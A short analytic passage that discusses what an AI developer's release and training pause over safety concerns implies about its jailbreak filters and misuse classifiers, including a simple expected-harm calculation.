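The company announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident prompted it.

The release pause is evidence that filters and monitoring have not made the practical problem easy. It is weaker evidence about disguised requests in particular, because the statement Johnson quotes gives no failure rates and does not describe the attacks that worried Anthropic. The published results also concerned chemical, biological and similar weapons, while the misuse classifiers may cover other subjects, such as hacking.

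The pause also doesn't mean the filters had got worse. The expected harm from jailbreaks is the number that succeed multiplied by the harm each one makes possible. If each successful jailbreak of a new model could do ten times as much harm, its filters would have to let through a tenth as many to keep the expected harm the same.
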